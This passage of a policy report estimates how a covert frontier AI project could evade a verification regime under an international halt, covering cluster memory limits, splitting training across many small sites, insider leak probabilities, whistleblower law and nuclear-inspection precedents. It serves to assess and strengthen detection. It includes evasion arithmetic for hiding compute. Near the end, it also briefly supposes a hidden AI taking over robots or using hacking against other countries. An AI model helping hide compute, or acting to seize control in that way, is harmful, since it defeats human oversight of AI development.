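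MIRI therefore added a second limit, which would also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This would reduce the largest model an unregistered site could train from about 240 billion weights to 91 billion. The post announcing the change said it would nearly double an evader's costs and require five times as many sites. The full report, published a month later, kept the fivefold increase in sites but put the extra cost of a 10^25 FLOP run at roughly 50 percent. On those figures, an evader would need about 170 sites instead of the 34 in the table, and the hardware would cost $46 million instead of $31 million.

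That change helps in the middle of the range but has no effect at either end, because the cheapest networks the simulator found for 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP already comply with the memory limit.

The limit also restricts training much more than inference. In the simulator, training takes about 14 bytes of memory per weight, while a finished model can often run with one byte per weight. An unregistered site could therefore run a stolen model roughly ten times as large as any it could train.

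### What many sites do to the chance of detection

Internet traffic is little more useful than satellite images or electricity records for detecting sites of 16 chips. Rahman finds that runs above 10^25 FLOP are possible with less than 40 Mbps per site, while the average American connection uploads at 57 Mbps. Encryption also hides the content of the traffic. Limiting every connection to 10 Mbps would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run about 90-fold, but it would also severely disrupt ordinary internet use. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* acknowledges that methods like DiLoCo threaten another proposed safeguard, limiting the data links between groups of chips.

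Spreading a project across many sites weakens chip counting less than it weakens other ways of detecting the project. The developer still has to obtain the chips, and needs more of them because distributed training is less efficient. Rahman estimates that a 10^25 FLOP run costs about three times as much over ordinary connections as in one place. An inventory showing that 100,000 H100s were missing would be just as alarming whether the chips were in one building or 6,250.

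Chips that report their location would further strengthen the count. A chip would answer a signal from a server at a known place, and the delay would show the farthest it could be from that server. Most chips already in use can't do this, and their owners can't add the feature. A project could also combine old untracked chips with newer ones, since distributed training works on mixed hardware.

More sites also mean more purchases, leases and deliveries, and more technicians who might reveal the project. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, failures would interrupt training in the running example about every half hour. If each interruption required a visit, technicians would constantly be traveling between thousands of addresses. The project could leave broken chips alone and keep training, but its network would shrink over time.

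A simple calculation shows how numbers count against the project. Suppose each site has a 0.1 percent chance of discovery during the run, independent of the others. The chance that inspectors find at least one is:

1 − 0.999^(number of sites)

The chance of discovering at least one site comes to 3 percent for 34 sites and 99.8 percent for 6,250. But discovering one site doesn't expose the project if having 16 chips is legal and the owner has a plausible story. Inspectors would need evidence that links the site to others. They would also need a lead before visiting a site, since inspections could be scarce. The United States and Russia made only 18 such inspections a year under their nuclear arms agreement. If inspectors found a link, Rahman recommends inspecting the suspected sites at the same time, because the newest training methods can continue after losing some of them.

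A few medium-sized sites would be more worrying for an assessor than the arrangement MIRI simulated, because they would involve far fewer addresses and staff than a network of thousands. With eight sites of 12,500 chips, the project in the running example would lose about a third of its effective compute by Epoch AI's figure, and the Grok 4 run would take about 219 days instead of 146. Each site would draw 12.5 MW with H100s, barely above the 10 MW at which satellite searches become unreliable, or 5.5 MW with the mix of chips that Google expects to have in Omaha in 2028. The sites would still be plainly illegal if found.

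The smaller project, with 10,000 chips and a stolen frontier model, can split up even more easily. It relies on reinforcement learning, in which chips spend much of their time running the model to produce attempts at a task. Separate sites can do this with little communication between them. In 2025, the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to improve QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-weight model. The machines that produced the attempts did four times as much computing as those that updated the weights. Satellites would struggle to find 10,000 chips even in one building, so splitting them up would mainly make the project harder to find from its electricity use.

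## Estimating what insiders would build and what they would reveal

A covert project needs people to choose its experiments, build its data centers and replace its broken chips. Their skill limits what the project can achieve, and any of them could expose it. An assessor therefore has to estimate how many people the project would employ and how likely it is that one of them would talk.

### How many people the project needs

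Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They add that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is commonly thought to be critical to frontier work. A looser definition that counted everyone who attends the top AI conferences would give about 70,000. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate of the researchers who matter.

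One project needs only a small part of this pool. DeepSeek credited about 200 people on its V3 model, and some of them were not researchers. A hidden project would also need builders, technicians and guards. Nobody has published a staffing plan for one, so for the running example the table groups an assumed 2,000 people by what they would know.

| Group | People (assumed) | What they would know |
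|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 300 | what the project is training and how far it has got |
| Officials, managers and security staff | 200 | the purpose and who ordered it |
| Operators and technicians | 300 | the number and type of chips |
| Builders and suppliers | 1,200 | the location, power supply and cooling |

On these figures, only 500 people need to know the project's purpose. Managers could tell the builders they were working on an ordinary data center. But a builder who suspects something can give inspectors the site's address, which a researcher working remotely may not know.

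The 300 researchers would be 6 percent of the 5,000. Scher guesses that if frontier research became a crime, the total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If the number of willing researchers fell in proportion, only 50 to 500 of the 5,000 would remain, spread across several countries. Scher calls the estimate speculative, and it fits private researchers better than those whose own government tells them the work is legal and vital to the nation.

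Outsiders might notice that known experts had disappeared. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American bomb project partly because papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing in journals. Under a halt, though, every frontier researcher would be expected to stop publishing, so inspectors would learn more by asking where those researchers now work.

### What a defecting researcher brings

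A covert project with enough money can buy chips and hire ordinary engineers. A researcher who defects from a leading company can also bring unpublished methods, a copy of the company's model weights, and a sense of which experiments are worth running.

Scher notes that secret methods are often small pieces of knowledge, which makes them hard to protect. A project without them would have to rely on open research, perhaps several months behind the frontier. At the sixfold slowdown estimated earlier, a project with a tenth of a leading company's research compute would need two years to make up four months of the company's progress.

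A defector with the right access could also copy the weights, which would reduce the size of a dangerous project from 100,000 chips to about 10,000. Scher doubts corporate security could withstand a capable state's hackers, so such a state might not need a defector.

Judgment about which ideas to pursue is harder to steal. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and somebody who has watched them fail knows which to skip. By the earlier estimates, experiments would add between 1.4 and 3.8 years to the running example's work on a model like Grok 4, so perfect advice could save at most that much time. No defector could save all of that time, because each knows only part of one company's work and the project would still have to adapt that work to its own chips.

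### A formula for leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a mathematical model to test whether conspiracies such as a faked moon landing could stay secret. It assumes that a single leak, deliberate or accidental, is enough to expose the secret:

chance of exposure = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

Here *N* is the number of people who know the secret, *t* is the number of years, and *p* is the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year. Grimes estimated *p* from three American scandals by assuming that each had at least a 50 percent chance of coming out by the time it did.

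| Scandal | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Chance per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment for syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

For 2,000 people over three years, the lowest rate gives:

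1 − (1 − 0.00000409)^2,000 ≈ 0.0081

1 − e^(−3 × 0.0081) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 percent

The FBI rate gives 69 percent for the same project. The next table shows how the result depends on the number of people who know.

| People who know | Chance of a leak in three years, lowest rate | Chance of a leak in three years, FBI rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 7% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 29% |
| 2,000 | 2.4% | 69% |
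| 10,000 | 11% | 94% |

The 2.4 percent estimate is low because Grimes deliberately chose assumptions that favored the conspirators. The PRISM figure counts everyone at the National Security Agency, although far fewer would have known about the program. If only 1,000 had known, the leak rate per person would be 30 times higher, and the chance of exposure in the running example would be 48 percent.

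The formula also understates the risk when leaks are likely, because it uses a yearly probability, which can't exceed one, where it should use the expected number of leaks. If each person had an independent chance of leaking each year, the FBI rate would give 77 percent instead of 69. At the lowest rate, the correction makes no difference.

Other problems could make the estimates too high. Grimes acknowledges that exposed conspiracies may be leakier than those that stay secret. All three cases come from a country with a free press and involve conduct that many insiders would find shameful. Staff in a police state who believed they were protecting their country might leak much less. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) applies the model to the pandemic but reuses the lowest rate, so it adds no new evidence about how often people leak.

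The model leaves out discovery by outsiders, including recruitment by foreign intelligence services. Recruiters look for people with access and a reason to talk, such as debts, a grievance or a child who wants to study abroad, so their chance of success depends on their effort as well as the size of the staff. If, for illustration, foreign services had a 10 percent chance each year of recruiting somebody in the project, the chance over three years would be 27 percent, eleven times the 2.4 percent from the formula. An assessor therefore shouldn't treat the formula's result as the total chance of exposure.

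Staff turnover also increases the number of people who know the secret, because those who leave still know it. If a fifth of the 2,000 left and were replaced each year, then after three years 3,200 people would have worked on the project.

### Three disclosures of secret weapons work

Historical cases show what insiders reveal and how long it can take. Mordechai Vanunu was a technician at Israel's nuclear center near Dimona from 1976 to 1985. He took about 60 photographs there, and the Sunday Times used them in October 1986, some 28 years after construction began. The United States had already identified the reactor by 1960, and American intelligence had concluded in 1974 that Israel had produced nuclear weapons. Vanunu revealed an underground plant for separating plutonium, which American visitors to Dimona had missed in the 1960s. Experts who studied his account estimated that Israel could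 have made 100 to 200 warheads, far more than most outsiders had supposed. Israeli agents abducted him before the story appeared, and he spent 18 years in prison.

Vladimir Pasechnik ran a laboratory in Leningrad for Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organization that developed biological weapons for the Soviet Union. He defected to Britain in October 1989, about 15 years after Biopreparat was set up and 14 years after the treaty banning such weapons came into force. Western governments had suspected a violation since an outbreak of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, but Pasechnik described a program about ten times as large as they had thought. Even after his defection, the program didn't end quickly. Western governments pressed Soviet leaders in private, and Russia admitted the violation only in 1992.

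Iran's uranium enrichment site at Natanz was exposed early. The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, announced its existence in August 2002, a year or two after construction began and before it had enriched any uranium. The lag is 17 years if counted from the start of the enrichment program in 1985. The group credited its own sources inside Iran, but others have argued that Israeli intelligence supplied the information or that American intelligence was already watching the site. The group also described Natanz as a fuel production plant, not an enrichment site. It is therefore unclear whether an insider discovered anything that foreign governments didn't know.

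The lags of 28, 15 and 17 years, measured from the start of each program, are all far longer than the running example would need. Outsiders became suspicious sooner, after about two years in the case of Dimona and five in the Soviet case. In both, the insider mainly added detail to what was already suspected. An assessor can reasonably expect insiders to confirm a lead from satellites or missing chips, but shouldn't count on one coming forward within three years.

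### Making it easier to talk

Vanunu's prison sentence shows why few people follow his example. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's term "defectible", which describes a conspiracy whose members would lose little and gain a lot by defecting. The parties to a halt could try to reduce what insiders lose by defecting and increase what they gain.

Scher lists 28 ways to verify a ban on AI research. Eight target covert projects, twelve target declared organizations such as AI companies, five cover the use of declared chips, and three aim to stop the spread of dangerous models and knowledge. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against covert projects. This ranking is an informal judgment, since nobody has tested these methods on hidden AI work.

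The model for rewards is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program, which gives people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A state running a covert project would pay no fine that could fund a reward, so other governments would have to offer a fixed sum. The 100,000 chips in the running example would cost about $3 billion at the MIRI draft's price, and a reward of 1 percent of that would be $30 million. Scher also suggests anonymous channels and asylum that extends to a whistleblower's family. Asylum may matter more than money to someone whose relatives the government could arrest.

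The reporting channels would have to lead outside the project. In the FBI case, the scientist Frederic Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997 before the scandal came out, but the superiors in a covert project would already know what was being hidden.

Inspectors could also question researchers directly. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff at the facilities they inspect. If each interviewer saw 200 people a year, it would take only 25 interviewers to cover all 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies. Scher suggests that a researcher's home country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but few people would reveal a state secret in front of their own government. Polygraphs would help little, since scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

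Sting operations would make recruiting for secret projects dangerous. If investigators sometimes posed as recruiters, researchers would have reason to report every approach, and real recruiters could not know who would report them.

Other proposals concern companies that used to do frontier research and would now only sell existing models. Full-time auditors could work inside these companies, as inspectors have at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Inspectors could oversee monitoring software on researchers' work devices, and AI tools could check the researchers' code for banned research. Several employees from different divisions might have to certify regularly that no such research was under way. Scher concedes that a highly competent adversary could get around these certifications.

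These measures would catch a company that broke the rules on its own premises, or an employee who did banned work on a company machine. They would reveal little about an undeclared laboratory. They would help against a covert state project mainly by recording who left the industry and where they went.

### What whistleblower law covers today

Existing law is much weaker than these proposals. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise never to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while the risks that worried them were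 not yet illegal. A halt would partly close this gap by making frontier development illegal.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would give AI workers specific federal protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. He tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, so the bill's prospects after that will depend on its Democratic sponsors.

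The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, security failures or serious dangers to the public. In their paper of the same name, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) judge that the bill already meets most standards of good practice. For example, it would give whistleblowers double back pay if they suffered retaliation, and stop employers from enforcing confidentiality agreements against them. But it would not cover staff of outside organizations that test a company's models, protect a foreign employee's visa, or offer rewards for reporting.

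California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, but protects mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed this group. A technician who noticed an unregistered hall of chips might not be protected. California's rules also may not last in their present form. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a package of bills in the House of Representatives would bring state frontier safety laws under federal control.

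The European Union protects whistleblowers more broadly. Its Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026, and covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. The AI Office opened an online reporting channel in November 2025. However, the AI Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, and the directive leaves the protection of classified information to other laws.

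American law has the same weakness. People with access to secret programs must report through official channels, which lead back to the government that runs the program. Current law could therefore help expose a company that broke a halt, but it would give almost no protection to a member of a classified state project.

### Objections about civil liberties and false reports

Monitoring researchers would subject people who have done nothing wrong to surveillance. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of the 28 methods for political repression, suppression of legitimate research or wider surveillance. The danger grows with the number of people covered. Checking on 500 critical researchers would be intrusive, but checking on everyone with basic technical knowledge of AI would mean watching tens of millions of people.

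Some of the proposed monitoring might also conflict with existing law in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. In September 2026 the state adopted new limits on how employers may monitor their staff, according to Dickinson Wright's *The Boss Is Watching. Now The Law Is Watching The Boss* (2026).

Whistleblower channels, which Scher considers minimally invasive, are more useful against a covert state project than the most intrusive methods, because the state would exempt its own people from those methods. That is a good reason to set up rewards and asylum for whistleblowers first, and to limit close monitoring to organizations that recently did frontier work.

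Rewards and asylum also give people a reason to lie. An Iraqi seeking asylum in Germany, whom American intelligence called Curveball, told German officials that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The United States used his claims to help justify its invasion of Iraq in 2003, and he later admitted that he had made them up. Under a halt that allowed the bombing of data centers, a false report could do just as much harm. A government might also invent an informant to get inspectors into a rival's military base.

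Paying informants only after inspectors confirm their reports would remove much of the incentive to lie for money. Claims about data centers are easier to check than claims about mobile laboratories. A building with 100,000 H100s should draw around 100 megawatts, so inspectors could check an informant's claim against the building's power use. That test would not work for a report about a site with 16 chips.

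### If AI systems do the research

All these estimates assume that people do most of the research. In its post on covert projects, MIRI judged that AI systems were not yet good enough to drive progress, but warned that this could soon change. By mid-2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement came into force. At that point, humans were still important to the companies' research, and IFP found only limited evidence that automation had sped up progress.

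Automation would make a covert project easier to staff. The project could run as many copies of one capable model as its chips allowed, instead of persuading 300 researchers to break the law. By the earlier estimate, running one copy for each researcher at OpenAI would take only about 3 percent of the chips in the running example. One defector who brought the weights of such a model could help the project more than a large group of human recruits.

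Fewer people would also know the project's purpose. If automation cut that number from 500 to 100, the chance that one of them would leak within three years would fall from 29 to 7 percent at the FBI rate, and from 0.6 to 0.1 percent at the lowest rate. Foreign intelligence services would also have fewer people to recruit, and interviews with known researchers would reveal less because the project might employ none of them.

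Automation helps inspectors in one respect, because they could monitor AI systems on declared chips far more closely than they could ethically monitor people, and could block requests for help with banned research. But a project that ran its own copy of a model on hidden chips would escape both controls. Scher therefore considers secret data centers the hardest problem in verifying a research ban, especially once AI systems can do the research themselves.

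In the running example, builders, suppliers and technicians make up 1,500 of the 2,000 people, and software can't yet pour concrete or replace a failed chip. An assessor who expects automated research should therefore sharply lower the estimate for leaks by researchers, but only slightly lower the estimate for these other workers. Reporting channels and rewards should also be open to electricians and delivery drivers, and an informant should be able to earn a reward for an address without knowing what the building is for.

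## Judging whether a government could keep a project secret

A government that carried out the project in the running example could do much to silence its 2,000 staff. It could classify the work, close the site, order the electricity company to keep the account secret and let shipments through customs without inspection. It could also set chips aside before signing a halt. The nuclear equivalent is to move some existing weapons to a secret site and leave them out of the state's declaration, which the National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) describes as the most straightforward way to cheat.

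However, no government controls everything that could expose a secret project. Rival intelligence services watch it, its own officials compete with one another, and it may depend on foreign suppliers. How much these risks matter depends on who in the government knows about the project.

### Three kinds of state project

| Who runs it | State powers it can use | Who could expose it from inside the country |
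|---|---|---|
| The national leadership | closed sites, utilities, customs, secrecy law, a false declaration | officials who oppose the project or lose a power struggle |
| The armed forces, without telling civilian leaders | military bases, classified budgets, military police | the treasury, civilian utilities, customs, the chip registry |
| A company that officials protect | building permits, blocked investigations, warnings before an inspection | competitors, lenders, customers, other government agencies |

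A project ordered by a country's leadership is the best placed to deceive inspectors, because every ministry can give them the same false account. But rival intelligence services would also look hardest for such a project. It is uncertain whether China's leaders would want one. Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work. A halt could change their aims, since a secret lead is worth more when everyone else has stopped.

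In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster speculates that a command complex the Chinese military is building could hide an AGI data center. He acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that a government committed to such a program would conceal the evidence. This argument is of little use to an assessor because it would apply equally well to any closed base.

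Armed forces that hide a project from their civilian leaders have more people to deceive. Brazil's military ran a secret nuclear program that outlasted military rule. In 1990 the civilian president, Fernando Collor, publicly closed a deep shaft that the air force had drilled, apparently for a nuclear test. Inspectors who suspect such a project may do better to take the evidence to the civilian leaders in private than to accuse the whole government.

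Military buyers also leave records. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years. The documents show the military acquiring advanced American chips and AI models trained on American compute. A secret program would not publish its purchases, but analysts could use these records to establish what normal buying looks like and notice when it changes.

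A protected company is probably the easiest project to find, because it keeps ordinary business records. The technology site Tom's Hardware reported that local authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai had authorized desert data centers that were to use restricted Nvidia chips, so the plans were on file. Universities can also provide cover. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) describes Chinese institutions that used their academic status to justify importing restricted chips while obscuring their ties to military and intelligence bodies. If a national government denies knowing about a protected company, inspectors can give it the evidence and see whether the government prosecutes.

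Foreign suppliers are a weaker check before a halt than after it. According to IFP, Huawei used shell companies to buy over two million chip dies made by TSMC, and the American government only learned of it later. News of the American controls on high-bandwidth memory leaked nearly six months before they took effect, which gave Huawei time to stockpile a year's supply. Negotiations for a halt would probably take longer than six months and attract far more attention. An assessor should therefore expect any government that intends to cheat to have acquired the chips it needs before it signs.

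### The covert Chinese project in Plan A

The AI Futures Project worked out in some detail how China might cheat on the deal in its scenario. The deal begins around the start of 2029, when the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents. China starts diverting chips a year earlier. In the branch with a covert project, it hides about 500,000.

That is 0.25 percent of the world's stock and a third of the group's median estimate of 1.5 million.

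The size of the stockpile limits where China could put it. At one kilowatt each, 500,000 H100-equivalents would draw 500 MW. Chips diverted in 2028 would be more efficient, and at the power-to-compute ratio projected for Google's Omaha site, the same capacity would draw 220 MW before cooling. A single site of that size would be comparable to Colossus. At 10 MW per site, roughly the limit for satellite searches, China would need at least 22 sites. It would probably have to choose between one very conspicuous campus and several dozen smaller sites with more staff and deliveries.

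About half of the world's chips in the scenario do AI research and development, so the covert project has a two-hundredth of the legal research compute. A 200-fold cut is equivalent to 2.3 tenfold cuts, so if each made an intelligence explosion six times slower, as the group estimates for the first:

6^2.3 ≈ 62

An acceleration that would take two months with all the legal research compute would then take the covert project about ten years. With 1.5 million chips, the factor falls to 26 and the time to a little over four years. The ends of the group's range for a tenfold cut, 3.5 and 8, give factors of 18 and 120 for the smaller project. This check is rough because it applies an estimate for one tenfold cut to much larger cuts. It also treats the legal chips as a single project, although competing companies would own them. But it shows that the result depends heavily on the number of hidden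 chips.

*Introducing Plan A* gives its own estimate of more than a decade as a reason not to let the deal run indefinitely, because a longer deal gives a hidden project more time.

The covert team could learn some methods from the research that legal developers must publish. The AI Futures Project therefore wants most legal progress to come from adding chips, which a covert project cannot copy. Critics doubt that governments could steer research so precisely. One commenter on the project's announcement guessed that regulation would slow algorithmic progress by no more than half, and preferred to limit the supply of chips.

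In a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the group said covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began after AI could fully automate coding. In the scenario, the deal begins a year before that. A government that hid its chips a year later could also hide a copy of an AI system able to do much of the research.

The group thinks somebody would very likely detect a project of this size by ordinary means. It is more confident of detection by 2040, when the scenario has reliable lie detectors and ways to audit AI systems without revealing private data. Neither technology exists today in a form that governments could depend on. *Plan A* lists both as technologies that developers should try to speed up.

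| Part of the story | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Start of diversion | one year before the deal | assumed |
| Competence of China and the United States | both carry out their plans well | assumed |
| World stock in early 2029 | 200 million H100-equivalents | scenario projection |
| Share China could hide | 0.1 to 1.4 percent | estimated, 80 percent interval |
| Size of the project in the branch | about 500,000 H100-equivalents | assumed |
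| Effect of a tenfold cut in research compute | 6 times slower | estimated from a model |
| Time to a decisive advantage | more than a decade | calculated from the group's models |
| Detection by ordinary means | very likely | judgment |
| Reliable lie detectors by 2040 | available | assumed |

One member of the group said that 100,000 hidden chips, the number in the running example, would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A but might bring more under a stricter, indefinite halt. By 2040, the hidden team could have made its methods 10 to 100 times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research.

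The commenter who preferred to limit chips put the chance that espionage would find such a project at over 70 percent, but showed no calculation. The same commenter argued that even a successful project would need factories, robots and drones to use its AI against other countries, and that these would be conspicuous in a world without advanced computing. Under Plan A, the legal economy would already contain huge numbers of robots and chips for a hidden AI to take over. The commenter's argument fails if the AI's main weapon is hacking, which needs no new factories.

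### The same questions for an American project

*Introducing Plan A* explains that the scenario assumes the United States acts wisely throughout, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when it would benefit. The scenario therefore doesn't cover what would happen if the United States cheated, which Chinese negotiators would ask about.

A national AI project already has support in Washington. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommended that Congress fund a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The program would have been public, and no halt was in force, but some of its supporters would still want it after a president signed an agreement to halt.

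An American project would be easier to start. Diverting 500,000 H100-equivalents would take the same 0.25 percent of the world's stock, but the government could get them from domestic companies without smuggling. It could put them in classified halls on campuses that already use hundreds of megawatts, and staff the halls with people who have built frontier models. It would also have the best model weights available, because it could order the companies to hand them over.

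The sales records would also favor the United States. Inspectors would trace chips mainly through the records of Nvidia, an American company, and TSMC, a Taiwanese one. China would have to trust those records or insist on auditing them itself. It would have reason to start recording American data center construction well before any deal.

Secrecy would still limit the project's size. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* calculates that after three years, a national project investing $244 billion a year could perform a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. At 40 percent utilization, 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents would perform 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP in the same time, about one-seventieth as much.

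The Manhattan Project suggests that a government can hide a large project from its own officials more easily than from foreign spies. It employed over 100,000 people, and Harry Truman learned its details only after he became president, yet Soviet intelligence had sources inside it, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Today's companies may be no better protected. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes the leading American AI laboratories as likely penetrated by China and other powers, and warns that American data centers rely on Chinese components that an adversary could compromise. The paper argues for better security, but the same weaknesses would help China detect an American violation. An American project might also have to survive hostile members of Congress, a free press and a change of president, which a Chinese project would not face.

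### How long secret nuclear plants stayed secret

Hidden nuclear plants are the closest historical comparison to a secret AI project. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) lists plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, the two ways to make material for a bomb. It covers 31 countries from 1939 to 2012. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* lists 253 plants and marks those that may have been secret during construction.

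The share of plants with that mark is not a usable base rate for cheating, because many date from before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 and their owners had not promised to declare anything. The dataset gives dates for construction and operation, but calculating a detection lag also requires the date when outsiders identified the plant, which an assessor has to find case by case. The table gives approximate dates for six cases, including two discussed earlier in connection with insiders.

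| Project | Work began | Outsiders identified it | Lag | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimona reactor, Israel | 1958 | 1960 | 2 years | aerial photographs and other intelligence |
| Electromagnetic enrichment, Iraq | about 1982 | 1991 | 9 years | a defector and inspections after a lost war |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | about 2000 | by 2002 | up to 2 years | disputed |
| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria | about 2001 | 2007 | 6 years | photographs taken inside |
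| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | about 2006 | by 2009 | up to 3 years | several intelligence sources |
| Yongbyon enrichment hall, North Korea | 2009 | 2010 | 1.5 years | North Korea showed it to visitors |

The median is about two and a half years. In that time, the project in the running example could finish six training runs the size of Grok 4's, but it would be far from completing the 12 years of research estimated earlier. The sample is small, and the true median is probably longer because the sample includes only projects that were discovered.

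Iraq is the most worrying case. International inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research center about twice a year and reported no diversion, because they checked only what Iraq had declared. Iraq did undeclared work elsewhere at the same center. Its largest electromagnetic enrichment plant, at Tarmiya, drew power from a substation of about 150 MW several kilometers away. David Kay, who led some of the early inspections, later described how outside analysts had missed this power supply. The running example would need only two thirds as much power. Satellites have improved greatly since then, but it would still be unsafe to assume that a large electrical load always reveals a site.

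American analysts noticed the building at al-Kibar in satellite images before they knew what it was. A false outer structure hid the reactor's shape. In 2007, photographs from inside showed that it was a reactor, and Israel bombed it that September. International inspectors did not visit until the following year, after Syria had cleared the site.

Western governments did better at Fordow, which Iran built inside a mountain near Qom. Satellites could photograph the tunnel entrances, and intelligence agencies had followed the site for some years before the American, British and French leaders announced its existence in September 2009. Iran had notified the inspectors a few days earlier, apparently because it knew others had found the plant. It did not begin enriching uranium there until over two years later, so governments discovered the plant before it produced any.

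North Korea's enrichment plant was at Yongbyon, one of the most closely watched nuclear sites in the world. Satellite images showed the building, but outsiders learned that it contained some 2,000 centrifuges only when American visitors walked through it.

In most of these cases, outsiders could see a building but needed other information to learn its purpose. The same would be true of a suspicious data center, which would also be harder to find without a known AI site nearby to draw attention to it.

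### How AI differs from nuclear material

Enriched uranium leaves particles that can be collected by wiping a surface. Inspectors found processed uranium at al-Kibar months after Syria had demolished the reactor. Chips leave no such trace, so a government with a week's warning of an inspection could move them, and inspectors would find only an empty hall with an unusually powerful cooling system.

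AI chips also have far more innocent uses than uranium centrifuges do, so finding a thousand of them is weaker evidence of a secret project. They might belong to a bank. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control is hardest when outsiders cannot tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and armed forces use it widely. Both conditions apply to AI.

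Nuclear programs usually have to build a special plant before they can make anything, which gives other governments years to notice. A covert AI team can install its chips in an existing building and start from copied weights. Iran's uranium stockpile provides a roughly similar head start. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* explains that enriching uranium to 60 percent accomplishes over 90 percent of the work needed for weapon-grade material, so a secret plant that starts with such uranium can be smaller and easier to hide. Stolen frontier weights would cut the size of a dangerous AI project from 100,000 chips to about 10,000.

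Destroying a covert project's known sites may not end it either. Iran Watch calculated that before the strikes of June 2025, Iran had enough 60 percent enriched uranium for 12 weapons. If half of it survived, that would still be enough for six. After an attack on a covert AI project, other governments would likewise need to know how many chips and copies of the weights had survived. A copy of the weights fits on ordinary storage devices, and nobody could prove that every copy was gone.

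The main advantage for inspectors is the amount of electricity a covert AI project needs. An enrichment plant the size of Fordow needs less than one megawatt for its centrifuges, while the running example needs 100 megawatts. This helps only with data centers large enough to distinguish from ordinary buildings.

### How much inspection a state can tolerate

Inspectors could resolve many of these doubts if governments let them into military bases and secret laboratories. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that states usually refuse for a good reason. Inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to help a rival attack. A deal is possible only if:

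inspection needed to catch cheating ≤ inspection the state can safely allow

They support this with three cases: Iraq's weapons programs after the Gulf War, great-power rivalry between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq feared that inspectors would help the United States locate Iraqi leaders and defenses. The fear was reasonable, since American intelligence did use the inspections to spy on Iraq's security services.

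In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman similarly objects that rivals could use Plan A's inspections to gather intelligence. Inspecting military AI systems might reveal which targets a country watches, how it plans to fight and which codes it can break. This is a particular problem for Plan A because it regulates what people do with chips. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, points out that Plan A's monitors could read most AI traffic as plain text through taps on the optical cables.

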